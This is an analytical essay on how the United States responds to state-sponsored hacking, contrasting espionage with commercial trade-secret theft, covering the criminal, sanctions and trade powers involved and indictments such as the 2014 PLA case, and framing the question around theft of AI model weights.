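# How the United States has penalised state hacking of government and corporate targets, and what this implies for stolen AI model weights

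## Spying, commercial theft and the penalties a state can impose

A state cyber intrusion is an unauthorised entry into a computer network by a government's own hackers or its contractors. The United States constantly suffers such intrusions and carries out many itself. Its responses as a victim have been very uneven. It has charged foreign officers with crimes, expelled diplomats, frozen assets and raised tariffs, and in at least one famous case it declined to name the culprit. The foreign services that come up most often are the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces; the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's civilian intelligence ministry; and the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service.

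Attribution means establishing who carried out an intrusion, and public attribution means officially naming them. Governments often identify intruders without naming them publicly, because an accusation can show the intruders how they were caught. Adam Segal (2022), in *U.S. Responses to the China Cyber Challenge*, gives this as one of two reasons the US government hesitated for years to confront China over stolen business secrets. The other was that it wanted China's help on issues it considered more important, such as the world economy and the Iranian and North Korean nuclear programmes.

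A penalty is any harm that the United States deliberately imposes in response to an intrusion, from a public accusation to tariffs. Penalties are used for deterrence by punishment, which discourages an act by making the actor expect to be penalised for it. Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it likely to fail, which for computer networks mostly means better defences.

AI model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, are a new and very valuable target for theft. Whoever copies them can run the model. (A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without taking the weights, by training another model on its outputs, which is called distillation.) American companies keep most of the valuable weights on their own systems. State-held weights would be those on government systems or under government control, whoever owned them. Whether a foreign intelligence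 service would face a heavier or lighter penalty for stealing state-held weights depends first on a rule that American officials apply to spying in general.

### The American rule

The rule separates two activities that can look identical on a network. Intelligence espionage is stealing information to inform a government's security or foreign policy, whoever holds the information. Commercial cyber theft is state hacking to steal business secrets and give the state's own companies an advantage. American officials expect every state to engage in intelligence espionage and consider it acceptable, but they call commercial cyber theft illegitimate.

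*The Norm against Economic Espionage for the Benefit of Private Firms*, by the law professor Samuel Rascoff, traces the American norm against spying for companies to the Nixon administration. A presidential advisory board considered whether spies should help American carmakers compete with Japanese ones and concluded that they should not. Jimmy Carter's CIA director, Stansfield Turner, wanted to reconsider but gave way when the agency's senior staff objected. The end of the Cold War revived the argument, and the CIA again opposed such spying. This norm was policy, and outsiders knew of it only through officials' statements.

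The US ban on spying for commercial advantage became a public, binding text in January 2014, after the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden had leaked documents on American surveillance. In Presidential Policy Directive 28 (PPD-28), the White House (2014) allowed agencies to collect foreign companies' private information only to protect the national security of the United States or its partners and allies, and prohibited collecting it to give American companies a competitive advantage. In October 2022, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Partial Revocation of Presidential Policy Directive 28* (2022) cancelled most of PPD-28, including that clause. The White House's *Executive Order 14086* (2022), signed the same day, restated the prohibition in nearly the same words. A later president could remove it with another order.

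The US prohibition on commercial spying is narrower than it sounds. In *The Precise (and Narrow) Limits On U.S. Economic Espionage*, Jack Goldsmith (2015) used a 2013 statement by James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, to identify what American agencies may still do. They may spy on foreign governments for economic ends and steal trade secrets from foreign companies. They may not steal those secrets on behalf of American companies, or pass the secrets to them, to make them more competitive. Under a footnote in PPD-28, catching a foreign firm breaking sanctions, for example, did not count as seeking a competitive advantage. American industry benefits from the spying that is allowed. Goldsmith cites a 1996 report in which the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic eavesdropping service, put the benefit to industry as a whole at tens of billions of dollars over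 several years.

### What the rule rests on

The simplest argument for tolerating espionage against governments is reciprocity, since a government that hacks foreign ministries is poorly placed to object when its own are hacked. *Deterring cyber-espionage requires a more intelligent US approach*, published in 2015 by the Dutch research institute Clingendael, argued that Washington could not legitimately retaliate for something it also does, and that retaliation would not deter anyone while American officials kept defending the practice. Donald Trump acknowledged in May 2026 that the United States also spies on China. Returning from a summit with Xi Jinping where he said the two had discussed hacking, he told reporters, "We spy like hell on them too" (Nextgov, *Trump says he and Xi discussed cyberattacks and spying between US, China*, 2026).

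*Trump leaves Maria Bartiromo speechless after suggesting US is hacking China*, in The Independent, describes an earlier television interview, from mid-2025, in which the interviewer complained that China had hacked American telephone networks and stolen intellectual property. Trump replied that the United States does such things too. Taken literally, his reply concedes conduct that the executive order forbids. It was offhand and changed no policy, but it is awkward for American diplomats trying to explain abroad the distinction between spying and commercial theft.

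Reciprocity does not explain why commercial theft should be off limits. Goldsmith argues that the rule serves American self-interest. The United States has more business secrets to lose than to gain and is very capable of spying for every other purpose, so the best rule for it bans only the kind of espionage that hurts it most. Rascoff finds this persuasive but incomplete, because the United States kept the rule even when its industry would have profited from dropping it, and other rich countries with plenty of secrets of their own did not adopt it. Rascoff adds two explanations from inside the agencies: the rule keeps companies from capturing the spy services, and it fits how intelligence officers see themselves. One officer told the future CIA director Robert Gates that he was "prepared to give my life for my country, but not for a company."

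That consensus has begun to weaken. In *Should American Spies Steal Commercial Secrets?*, Stewart Baker (2025), a former general counsel of the NSA, called for a cautious experiment in stealing commercial secrets, probably starting with defence contractors. In March 2026 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, recommended sharing government intelligence on foreign commercial actors with American companies as part of a plan to slow China's industrial advance (ITIF 2026). If Washington adopted Baker's proposal, the same reciprocity problem that already hampers its response to ordinary spying would also undermine its case for punishing commercial theft.

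International law provides little basis for distinguishing spying from commercial theft. No treaty forbids espionage. According to CCDCOE's *Peacetime cyber espionage*, a guide from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, cyber espionage is generally not illegal between states. However, the majority view in the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a non-binding study of how international law applies to cyber operations, is that calling an operation espionage does not make it lawful. The prevailing opinion is that international law does not treat economic espionage separately. Joel Brenner, a former head of American counterintelligence, has argued that world trade rules on intellectual property do single out theft for commercial gain, but states have reached no consensus that those rules protect trade secrets against a foreign government's spies.

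Domestic law does not draw a line between spying and commercial theft either. Breaking into the Pentagon's computers violates American criminal law just as breaking into a steelmaker's does. Goldsmith (2014) made this point in *The U.S. Corporate Theft Principle*, two days after the Justice Department announced its first charges against Chinese officers for hacking companies, and concluded that the government was enforcing its statutes selectively to fit a national security policy. When Washington leaves intelligence espionage unpunished, it is seldom because no law covers it.

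### China's objection

China has never accepted the distinction between economic and security espionage. Wang (2015), a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, writes in *The Suspect and the Victim* that the United States insists on separating the two, while China holds that all cyber espionage is unacceptable. In a June 2014 speech, quoted by Segal in *The Top Five Cyber Policy Developments of 2014*, Chinese vice foreign minister Li Baodong accused "an individual country" of having "drawn lines out of its selfish interests".

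Xi promised in 2015 that China would not steal business secrets to benefit its companies, and the G20 group of large economies made a similar statement that year. Segal doubts that Chinese officials ever accepted the distinction between spying and commercial theft, and Baker notes that neither China nor the G20 has renewed its commitment.

Chinese officials publicly deny American hacking charges and accuse the United States of hacking. When the United States charged four members of the Chinese military in 2020 over a break-in at the credit-reporting company Equifax, a Foreign Ministry spokesman said that China's government and military had never engaged in cyber theft of trade secrets, China Daily (2020) reported. In the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on U.S. Indictment on 12 Chinese Nationals* (2025), another spokesman called the United States the world's leading "hacking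 empire". China's own accusations do not follow the American distinction between spying and commercial theft. In December 2024, its computer emergency centre alleged that American intelligence had attacked two technology companies to steal trade secrets, CyberScoop reported. Ten months later, according to Associated Press' *China accuses U.S. National Security Agency of using ‘special cyberattack weapons’* (2025), China objected just as strongly to an alleged attack on its national time centre, a state body.

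China is not the only country that does not follow the American rule. Rascoff quotes Michael Hayden, who ran both the NSA and the CIA, as saying that only four other countries observe a version of it, presumably the close intelligence allies Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Baker does not accept even those, pointing out that British law treats the country's economic well-being as a legitimate aim of intelligence work.

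### Target and purpose

The American rule depends on a state's motive for stealing, regardless of its target. Motive and target can combine in four ways.

| Target | Intelligence purpose | Commercial purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Government agency | The theft of US federal personnel records, which came to light in 2015 | No clean case; the nearest is the Chinese campaign behind the charges of December 2018 |
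| Company | American spying on Petrobras, Brazil's national oil company, and on the Chinese equipment maker Huawei | PLA hacking of Westinghouse, U.S. Steel and others, the subject of the 2014 charges |

The campaign in the top right cell is an imperfect example, included because no better one was available. BreakingNews.ie's *China calls US arrogant and selfish after hacking indictment* (2018) reports charges against two Chinese citizens for taking trade secrets and other sensitive information from both agencies and corporations, so the targets and probably the purposes were mixed. SolarWinds falls in both rows of the intelligence column because the SVR used one supplier's software to reach both federal agencies and companies.

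The bottom left cell also includes American victims. Equifax is a company, but its files on ordinary Americans' finances are surely more useful to a spy service looking for recruits than to a Chinese manufacturer. The United States still brought charges. Thefts of weapons designs are harder to classify. Baker mentions Chinese thefts of plans for the F-35 and F-22 fighters. A state that uses such plans to build better aircraft is neither informing its foreign policy nor mainly helping its companies sell more, so these thefts fit neither category. The same could be true of stolen model weights, which can be equally useful to an army and a software company.

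Public debate tends to focus on the target of state hacking rather than its purpose. When Attorney General Eric Holder announced the 2014 charges, he described them as the first against known state actors for infiltrating American "commercial targets", a phrase that describes the victims. Gady's *How the U.S. Is Trying to Shape Norms in Cyberspace* quotes at length the Washington Post's account of the personnel-records decision. That account contrasts a restrained response to breaches of "government-held data" with a forceful one to "economic espionage", so it defines one category by target and the other by purpose. Mixing the two is usually harmless, since agencies hold few secrets that a company could sell, but it misleads when a company holds something that a foreign government wants for its own security.

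Destructive attacks and election interference are a different subject because neither is theft. When North Korean hackers wrecked Sony Pictures' computers in 2014, for example, the damage and the threats over a film mattered more than anything they copied.

### The penalties, from mildest to heaviest

The penalties below are in rough order of severity, because an arrest harms the person arrested far more than sanctions harm a ministry, and a tariff can be small.

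| Penalty | Who decides | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Public accusation | The White House, with the intelligence agencies and the State Department | The accused state, in reputation |
| Criminal charges | Justice Department prosecutors and a grand jury | The named hackers, who risk arrest if they travel |
| Arrest | Police and courts, often in a third country | The suspect |
| Sanctions on individuals | The Treasury, under powers from the president or Congress | The named person |
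| Sanctions on state bodies and their suppliers | The Treasury; the Commerce Department for export limits | The organisation, and American firms that lose its custom |
| Expulsions | The president and the State Department | Foreign officials, and usually American diplomats in return |
| Trade measures | The president and the US Trade Representative | Exporters in the other country, and American importers |
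| Covert action | The president | The other state's systems, and both sides if it escalates |

An indictment is a formal criminal charge by a US grand jury, and prosecutors can obtain one against people they have no prospect of arresting. Segal reports that officials defend such charges on the grounds that a young hacker who hopes to visit the United States one day may think twice. Arrests are rare because China and Russia do not hand over their own officers. Robert Knake, a former White House cybersecurity official whom Rascoff cites, has said that arrests and expulsions played an important part in deterring spies during the Cold War, but spies then generally had to be in the country to steal anything.

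Blocking sanctions freeze the US assets of a person or organisation and bar Americans from dealing with them. They do the most harm to people and firms with money or customers in the West, which an intelligence officer on a government salary may not have. The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations that cannot receive US goods or technology without a licence. The law firm Steptoe's *FBI warns of evolving tactics in trade secret theft and economic espionage* notes that the Treasury only recently imposed its first sanctions under a 2022 act against the theft of American intellectual property.

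Trade measures affect whole industries, including firms that stole nothing, which are the majority. Asia Times reports that Katherine Tai, as US Trade Representative, defended keeping tariffs on China partly to stop cyber theft. Governments also impose tariffs for several other reasons, so it is hard to say how much of any tariff is a penalty for hacking.

Covert action is the hardest to count, because a successful operation may never become public. In 2015 Clingendael thought it was the most likely American response to the theft of personnel records, and suggested that one possible aim was to breach China's internet censorship temporarily. Such an operation could send Beijing a message without formal attribution. It would also risk a severe crisis, because China's leaders would see it as an attack on their political security. The Pentagon's lawyers have left room for operations of this general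 kind. In 2020 its general counsel argued that international law does not generally ban entering another state's networks without consent, as long as the operation stops short of force or prohibited intervention, and offered traditional espionage as a useful analogy.

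## Which legal powers fit which kind of intrusion

Apart from covert action, almost every penalty that the United States can impose on foreign hackers is based on a public legal text that sets out what the government must show, whom it may punish and how. American criminal law covers both spying and commercial theft, but several of the sanctions and trade powers do not cover both, so whether the government may use them can depend on the hackers' motive or the kind of information they took.

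### Criminal law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, applies to foreign officials as well as ordinary criminals. Under the U.S. Code, it covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information from a federal department or agency, or from almost any computer used in interstate or foreign commerce. Prosecutors do not have to prove a commercial motive. Entering a non-public government computer is a separate offence, even if the intruder takes nothing. Another clause covers consumer-reporting agencies' files on individuals, which fits the Equifax break-in almost exactly. The act exempts authorised work by American intelligence agencies but not by foreign ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime* lists espionage among the threats the act protects federal computers against.

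Motive affects the sentence. Stealing information from an agency or a company carries up to one year in prison for a first offence. The maximum rises to five years if the thief acted for commercial advantage or private financial gain, if the information was worth more than $5,000, or if the theft furthered another crime. Most espionage worth prosecuting would probably meet one of the last two conditions. A more serious offence, which carries up to ten years, seems designed for spies. It covers people who hack into a computer, obtain information the government protects for national defence or foreign relations reasons, and pass it on or keep it, with reason to believe it could harm the United States or help another country.

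Section 1831 of the Economic Espionage Act does not require a commercial purpose either, despite the act's name. The U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* (2021) requires prosecutors to show that the defendant knowingly stole, copied or received a trade secret, intending or knowing that this would benefit a foreign government, a body it controls or its agent. They must prove each element beyond a reasonable doubt, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Economic Espionage*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court for the western states. An individual faces up to 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine. An organisation can be fined up to $10 million or three times the secret's value to it, whichever is greater.

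Section 1831 covers only trade secrets. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021) restricts these to business, financial, scientific, technical and similar information that the owner has tried to keep secret. The information must also have economic value because others who could profit from it do not know it. A turbine design would qualify, but a diplomatic cable would not, and a security-clearance file almost certainly would not. A contractor's design copied from a Pentagon server might still qualify, because the definition depends on who owns the secret and not on where it is stored.

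### Tariffs, export limits and expulsions

Section 301 of the Trade Act, which lets the United States impose tariffs as a penalty, is the hardest of these powers to apply to ordinary spying. Under the U.S. Code, the US Trade Representative must find that a foreign country's act, policy or practice burdens American commerce. Stealing a diplomat's emails is hard to describe that way, though it may do serious damage. The Trade Representative must also find the conduct unreasonable, discriminatory or unjustifiable. Conduct is "unjustifiable" if it violates the international legal rights of the United States, in which case the Trade Representative must act, with some exceptions, and the response must match the burden in value. Conduct need only be unfair to be "unreasonable", and inadequate protection of trade secrets can count. The resulting duties may fall on any of the country's goods.

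The Entity List is far more flexible. *License requirements that apply to entities acting or at significant risk*, a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), requires "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that a foreign organisation has acted, or may well act, against American national security or foreign policy interests. The rule's examples include supporting terrorism and obstructing export inspections. None mentions hacking, but the examples are only illustrative, and the test does not depend on the motive or the type of victim. Each organisation's entry specifies which goods and technology require a licence, so the harm to the organisation depends on how much of them it buys.

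Expelling diplomats requires the least justification. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations lets a host government declare a foreign diplomat unwelcome at any time without giving a reason. The United States can therefore use expulsion in response to any intrusion, but it affects only officials posted in the country, who are seldom the hackers.

*President Trump's Cyber Strategy and Executive Order Combating Cybercrime* (Archie, Boynton and colleagues, 2026) describes Donald Trump's executive order of March 2026 as targeting transnational criminal organisations. Under the order, governments that tolerate such groups may lose aid or face sanctions, trade penalties, visa restrictions and the expulsion of complicit officials, according to FindKnowDo's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Transnational Cybercrime*. These threatened penalties are for states that shelter criminals,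 so they do not obviously cover an intelligence service that steals government secrets for its own use.

### The cyber sanctions order of 2015

Most blocking sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. It lets a president freeze foreign assets after declaring a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Barack Obama declared one over hacking on 1 April 2015, in the White House's *Executive Order 13694* (2015). The order allowed the Treasury Secretary, after consulting the Attorney General and the Secretary of State, to freeze the assets of anyone responsible for hacking that came largely from outside the United States. The hacking had to pose or contribute to a significant threat to American national security, foreign policy or economic health. It also had to have the purpose or effect of causing at least one of four harms:

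- harming a computer or network that supports a critical infrastructure sector, or significantly compromising its services;
- significantly compromising the services of an organisation in such a sector;
- significantly disrupting the availability of a computer or network;
- stealing money or other economic resources, trade secrets, personal identifiers or financial data on a significant scale, if the theft was "for commercial or competitive advantage or private financial gain".

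Only the last of these harms was theft, and the order covered it only if the thief had a specified motive. A separate clause covered companies abroad that knowingly received or used stolen trade secrets, even if they had no part in the hacking. The Treasury could also sanction people who gave the hackers material support. The order barred the hackers and their helpers from entering the United States, and the Treasury did not have to warn them before freezing their assets.

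Congress had taken a similar approach a few months earlier. A December 2014 law lets the president freeze the assets of foreigners who knowingly take part in or benefit from significant online theft of technology or proprietary information developed by United States persons (American citizens, residents and organisations). The proprietary information must be commercially valuable. The 2022 act, which the Treasury recently used for the first time to impose sanctions, likewise covers the trade secrets of United States persons. Neither law fits the theft of an agency's own personnel or diplomatic files.

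### How the order came to cover government networks

Obama widened the 2015 order after Russian interference in the 2016 election. The White House's *Executive Order 13757* (2016) added a fifth harm: tampering with, altering or stealing information with the purpose or effect of interfering with elections. The order now covered theft of information without a commercial or financial motive, but only in connection with elections. The amendment did not mention access to government networks, and it kept the wording about commercial advantage.

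On 16 January 2025, four days before Joe Biden left office, Executive Order 14144 changed the sanctions criteria in the original order, which was almost ten years old. Section 9 of the new order, *Taking Additional Steps with Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (White House, 2025), allowed the Treasury to sanction people for gaining, or trying to gain, unauthorised access to a computer belonging to an American person or organisation, an ally or "the United States". The new clause requires no motive or theft, so it covers a foreign spy who breaks into a federal agency.

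The same rewrite made commercial theft easier to sanction. Biden broadened "trade secrets" to cover intellectual property and confidential business information. He also removed the word "significant" from the test for most of the listed harms, so commercial theft need only contribute to "a threat". Unauthorised access must still pose or contribute to a "significant threat", so the Treasury has to show a more serious threat to punish spying on an agency than to punish stealing for a rival company.

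Trump kept the access clause, but the White House's *Executive Order 14306* (2025), signed that June, changed "any person" to "any foreign person" in the criteria. Defense One (2025) reported the official explanation that the change would prevent misuse against domestic political opponents and make clear that the sanctions do not apply to election-related activities. However, the amendment did not delete the election clause. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026) extended the emergency for another year from April 2026.

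A separate and much broader order has applied to Russia since April 2021. The White House's *Executive Order 14024* (2021) allows sanctions on anyone who engages in "malicious cyber-enabled activities" for the Russian government or for its benefit. It does not define those activities, and it requires no commercial motive, particular victim or minimum amount of damage. The Treasury or the State Department can also list a Russian government agency simply for being one, or a company for working in Russia's technology sector. As under the 2015 order, the sanctions freeze assets and ban entry to the United States. The order cannot be used against Chinese hackers working for China.

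### The same database, stolen twice

To see what the amendments changed, suppose that an American defence contractor and a federal agency each hold a copy of a database with the names, identity numbers, salaries and skills of 50,000 engineers. Hackers employed by a foreign ministry copy the database from the contractor and give it to a state-owned rival, which uses it to hire engineers away. The same hackers later copy it from the agency for their country's intelligence service, which searches it for people to recruit as spies. Neither theft disrupts any computers.

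| Power | Contractor's copy, for a rival firm | Agency's copy, for an intelligence service |
|---|---|---|
| Order 13694, 2015 wording | Covered, if the theft and the threat are significant | Not covered: no commercial or financial motive |
| Order 13694, current wording | Covered, if the theft contributes to a threat | Covered as unauthorised access, if the threat is significant |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Up to five years in prison | One year, or five if the data is worth over $5,000; ten if it is protected security information and the hackers pass it on or keep it |
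| Section 1831 | Possible, if the database is a trade secret | Possible, but harder to prove |
| Section 301 | Possible, if the theft reflects a state practice that burdens commerce | Very hard to use |

The 2015 order named personal identifiers, so the data qualified in both cases, and the agency theft fell outside the order only because of its purpose. If the hackers had taken the contractor's copy for the intelligence service, that theft would have fallen outside the order too. The current wording would cover that theft, because the contractor is a United States person whose computer the hackers entered.

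Treasury lawyers might have argued that the 2015 wording covered the theft. If the agency had to shut down its network to remove the intruders, the theft arguably had the effect of disrupting a computer system. If the ministry had paid a private hacking firm for the database, the firm arguably acted for private financial gain. Neither argument works well against a salaried officer who quietly copies a file. The critical-infrastructure clauses do not help much either, because copying a database need not harm a computer or interrupt a service.

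Whether Section 1831 applies is less certain in both cases. A jury might accept that the database has economic value because rival employers lack it. That is easier to argue for the contractor, which competes for these engineers, than for an agency that sells nothing.

### Missing powers or a choice

The gap in the 2015 cyber sanctions order lends some support to the idea that Washington responded weakly to spying on agencies because it lacked the legal means. When the theft of federal personnel records came to light that year, the order did not cover quiet theft for intelligence purposes. Sanctions did not cover such theft by Chinese hackers until January 2025. Having a power already in place matters because the Treasury can then act by adding a name to a list, whereas a new power requires the president to sign an order that Congress, allies and the accused state will all read.

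Even so, the government had other powers throughout. The U.S. Code's *Fraud and related activity in connection with computers* (2014) already contained the computer-crime law, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) already contained the Entity List's broad test. When Obama announced the cyber sanctions, in a statement printed just before the White House's *Letter to Congressional Leaders on Blocking the Property of Certain Persons* (2015), he said he would use existing powers (diplomacy, trade tools and law enforcement) and described the order as "adding a new authority". Expelling diplomats required no new law either.

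The president could also amend the sanctions order when its criteria were too narrow. Obama did so in December 2016, as soon as he wanted to punish election interference. His amendment also froze the assets of everyone named in an annex, so the president could sanction people directly, without the Treasury first showing that they met the criteria. Biden created the Russian order by declaring an emergency and writing criteria to suit it. Either president could have done this for Chinese spying on federal agencies. He would have had to find that the spying posed an unusual and extraordinary threat to national security, which would hardly have been difficult after the loss of millions of personnel files.

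The sanctions appear to leave out ordinary spying deliberately. Obama's phrase "commercial or competitive advantage" closely tracks the distinction in PPD-28, his directive of the year before. Officials had just written that rule for American spies, so they probably had the distinction in mind when they drafted the sanctions.

In *OPM and Where The Lines Are*, the lawyers Kohne and Turetsky (2015) saw the same policy in the government's public statements that summer. After the breach at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which held the records, Vice President Biden and Treasury Secretary Jack Lew publicly criticised China for stealing from companies rather than for the breach. Kohne and Turetsky doubted that reluctance to name China as the culprit fully explained this, because James Clapper had already called China the leading suspect and added that American spies would not have hesitated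 to do the same.

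## Criminal charges for hacking companies, from 2014 onward

On 1 May 2014, a grand jury in western Pennsylvania indicted five members of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), the first American indictment of foreign officers for hacking companies. The Justice Department kept the charges sealed until 19 May. Its press statement, *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations*, describes six American victims in the nuclear power, metals and solar industries.

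### Five officers and six victims

*United States of America v. Wang Dong* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2014) says the five worked in Shanghai for Unit 61398, part of the army's signals intelligence department. Wang Dong, Sun Kailiang and Wen Xinyu broke into the victims' computers, while Huang Zhenyu and Gu Chunhui managed the web domains that the others relied on. The group mostly used spearphishing emails, which seem to come from a colleague and carry a file or link that installs malicious software. The software then connected to the group's domains to receive instructions. Someone usually switched the domains at one provider on for the Shanghai working day and off for lunch, evenings and weekends.

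The table shows what prosecutors said the hackers took. The first count, conspiracy, covers all six victims, and the last column shows how many of the other 30 counts concern each one.

| Victim | What the hackers allegedly took | Its dealings with China at the time | Counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westinghouse, a builder of nuclear plants | Design specifications for pipes, their supports and their routes through a plant; executives' emails | Building four plants for a Chinese state company and negotiating over more | 17 |
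| SolarWorld, a maker of solar panels | Thousands of emails and files on finances, production and legal strategy | Leading a US trade case against Chinese manufacturers | 0 |
| U.S. Steel | Names and descriptions of more than 1,700 computers | Fighting trade cases against Chinese steelmakers | 2 |
| Allegheny Technologies, a maker of specialty metals | Usernames and passwords of at least 7,000 employees | Running a joint venture with a Chinese company while fighting a trade dispute | 5 |
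| The United Steelworkers union | Senior staff's emails about trade strategy | Campaigning against Chinese trade practices | 6 |
| Alcoa, an aluminium producer | At least 2,907 emails and 863 attachments | Buying a stake in a foreign mining company with a Chinese state company | 0 |

The Westinghouse specifications would have saved a competitor much of the cost of designing similar pipework. In their emails, the executives discussed how to negotiate with the Chinese customer and whether it might become a rival. SolarWorld's files were even more useful to a competitor. They included spreadsheets showing how long the company could survive a financial shock, the cost of everything it used in production, and confidential messages with its lawyers about the trade case. A Chinese manufacturer could have used them to work out how far and for how long it needed to cut prices to ruin SolarWorld. The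 computer lists and passwords stolen from U.S. Steel and Allegheny were not business secrets themselves, but they would have made later intrusions much easier.

The best evidence of a commercial purpose is that several Chinese companies had hired the unit to provide information technology services. Huang helped one state-owned company, which was fighting trade cases against some of the victims, build a secret database of intelligence on the iron and steel industries, including American firms. But prosecutors did not trace any stolen file to a Chinese company. They described what a competitor could have done with the material, and relied on the timing of the thefts and the unit's outside work to suggest who wanted it.

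Although officials presented the case as economic espionage, most of the charges were for ordinary computer crimes. The charges included one count of conspiracy, eight of unauthorised access to obtain information, 14 of damaging computers and six of aggravated identity theft. Only the last two counts, for economic espionage and trade-secret theft, concerned trade secrets, and both were based on a single file of Westinghouse pipe specifications that Sun allegedly copied on 6 May 2010.

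### Spying on trade disputes

The six counts about the union are the hardest to reconcile with the American distinction between spying and commercial theft. The United Steelworkers has no technology for a Chinese company to copy. Wen allegedly took emails from six senior staff, including the union's president, on the day the union called on the US government to protect the car-parts industry, and again two days after the union urged Congress to allow duties on subsidised Chinese exports. A trade ministry would want these emails for the same reason it would want another government's negotiating brief. American agencies are allowed to collect such information too, provided it is not for American companies.

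The prosecutors' answer throughout the indictment is that Chinese companies stood to gain. They argued that the stolen messages would help a "competitor or adversary in litigation", and some opponents in these disputes were companies, including the one that had hired the unit. John Carlin, then head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, said in the department's statement that state hackers who spy "for economic advantage" were not immune from the law. This answer is convincing for SolarWorld and U.S. Steel, whose opponents were manufacturers facing heavy duties. It is less convincing for the union, which was trying to influence American trade policy and was commenting on a case at the World Trade Organization, where only governments can be parties.

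Prosecutors did not have to win this argument to get a conviction. Besides commercial advantage, they alleged that the information was worth more than $5,000 and that the hacking furthered an invasion of privacy, and proving any one of the three would have been enough. A jury could therefore have convicted the officers over the union's emails without deciding whether a Chinese company benefited.

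China's Foreign Ministry protested on 20 May in a statement titled "China Reacts Strongly to US Announcement of Indictment Against Chinese Personnel" (cited in *Attribution by Indictment*, a legal article on these prosecutions). China also suspended a cyber working group that the two governments had set up the year before.

None of the five officers has stood trial. Goldsmith pointed out the day after the announcement that they might claim immunity as foreign officials if they were brought to court, although he thought this would probably fail. He also doubted that prosecutors could prove such detailed allegations in court without revealing a lot about how the United States spies on the Chinese government.

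### The cases that followed

Later cases vary widely in both motive and outcome. The table includes one Russian case because it led to a prison sentence.

| Case | Charges made public | Arrests | Outcome | Purpose of the theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Su Bin, who helped military hackers | 2014 | Canada, 2014 | 46 months in prison | Military |
| Yahoo, hacked for Russian intelligence | March 2017 | One of four defendants, in Canada | 60 months in prison for that defendant | Intelligence |
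| Boyusec, a Chinese security company | November 2017 | None known | No trial | Commercial |
| Yanjun Xu, an MSS officer | October 2018 | Belgium, 2018 | 20 years in prison, cut short by a prisoner exchange | Commercial, without hacking |
| APT10, a Chinese hacking group | December 2018 | None known | No trial | Mixed |
| Equifax, a credit-reporting company | February 2020 | None known | No trial | Probably intelligence |
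| Xu Zewei, a contractor for the MSS | July 2025 | Italy, 2025 | Not guilty plea; no trial reported by October 2026 | Mixed |

Police made every arrest in the table outside the country that the accused allegedly worked for. A hacker's risk of arrest therefore depends mainly on whether he travels or lives abroad.

Su Bin, who worked at a small aerospace firm, told Chinese military hackers which files to steal about the C-17 transport plane and the F-35 fighter, according to *Persistent Enforcement* (Hinck and Maurer, 2020), a study of American charges against state-backed hackers. Canadian police arrested him a few weeks after the PLA indictment became public. The arrest attracted far less publicity than the indictment, but Hinck and Maurer cite later reporting that Chinese officials considered the arrest more significant. Their main source for this is a book co-written by Carlin, who had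 an interest in showing that the prosecutions worked. Still, it would make sense for Chinese officials to worry more about losing a collaborator than about charges against officers who were safe in Shanghai.

Prosecutors charged three people linked to Boyusec with hacking Siemens, Moody's Analytics and the technology company Trimble. Security researchers had connected Boyusec to the MSS, but prosecutors did not publicly allege that the state was involved. The opening page of the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Wu Yingzhuo* (2017) lists ordinary trade-secret theft, which does not require proof that a foreign government benefited, but not economic espionage. The department's *U.S. Charges Three Chinese Hackers* dates some of the alleged trade-secret thefts to between December 2015 and March 2016, just after Xi promised to stop such hacking. Leaving the government out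 of the charges allowed China to deny responsibility. Boyusec closed about a month after the charges became public.

Yanjun Xu was a much more important defendant, because he was an MSS officer in American custody. His case concerned trade secrets from aviation companies, not hacking. Within weeks of his extradition, prosecutors also charged two officers from the MSS branch in Jiangsu province, and hackers they had allegedly recruited, over the hacking of a French-American aerospace venture. American authorities could not arrest those defendants. An American court sentenced Xu to 20 years in prison in 2022, and the United States sent him home in a prisoner exchange two years later.

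The APT10 charges came closest to treating agencies and companies alike. Prosecutors accused Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong of working with the MSS to break into managed service providers, which run computer systems for many other businesses. The campaign allegedly lasted 12 years. Courthouse News reported that the government victims included NASA, the Department of Energy and the Navy. Hinck and Maurer note that the Trump administration used this indictment to formally accuse China for the first time of breaking its 2015 promise, and that 12 American allies issued supporting statements. That accusation concerned the commercial theft, and it is hard to know whether prosecutors would have brought charges for the government breaches alone.

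### Companies hacked for intelligence

The Yahoo and Equifax cases show that the United States has brought charges over spying as well as commercial theft. In the Yahoo case, prosecutors charged two officers of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, and two criminals who worked with them. Hinck and Maurer classify the theft as espionage. Canadian police arrested one of the criminals, Karim Baratov, and an American court later sentenced him to 60 months in prison. In May 2019, prosecutors charged a Chinese citizen and an unnamed accomplice with stealing data on nearly 80 million customers of the health insurer Anthem. Researchers had already linked that breach to hackers working for the Chinese state, according to Lawfare.

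The Equifax charges are the clearest exception because the defendants were serving members of the PLA and the stolen files were very useful for spying. When he announced the charges, Attorney General William Barr acknowledged that the United States does not normally prosecute foreign military and intelligence officers for their ordinary work abroad, but he argued that indiscriminate theft of civilians' personal data on such a scale was different. That justification is based on the number and type of people affected, so it would apply just as well to a large theft of civilian records from a federal agency.

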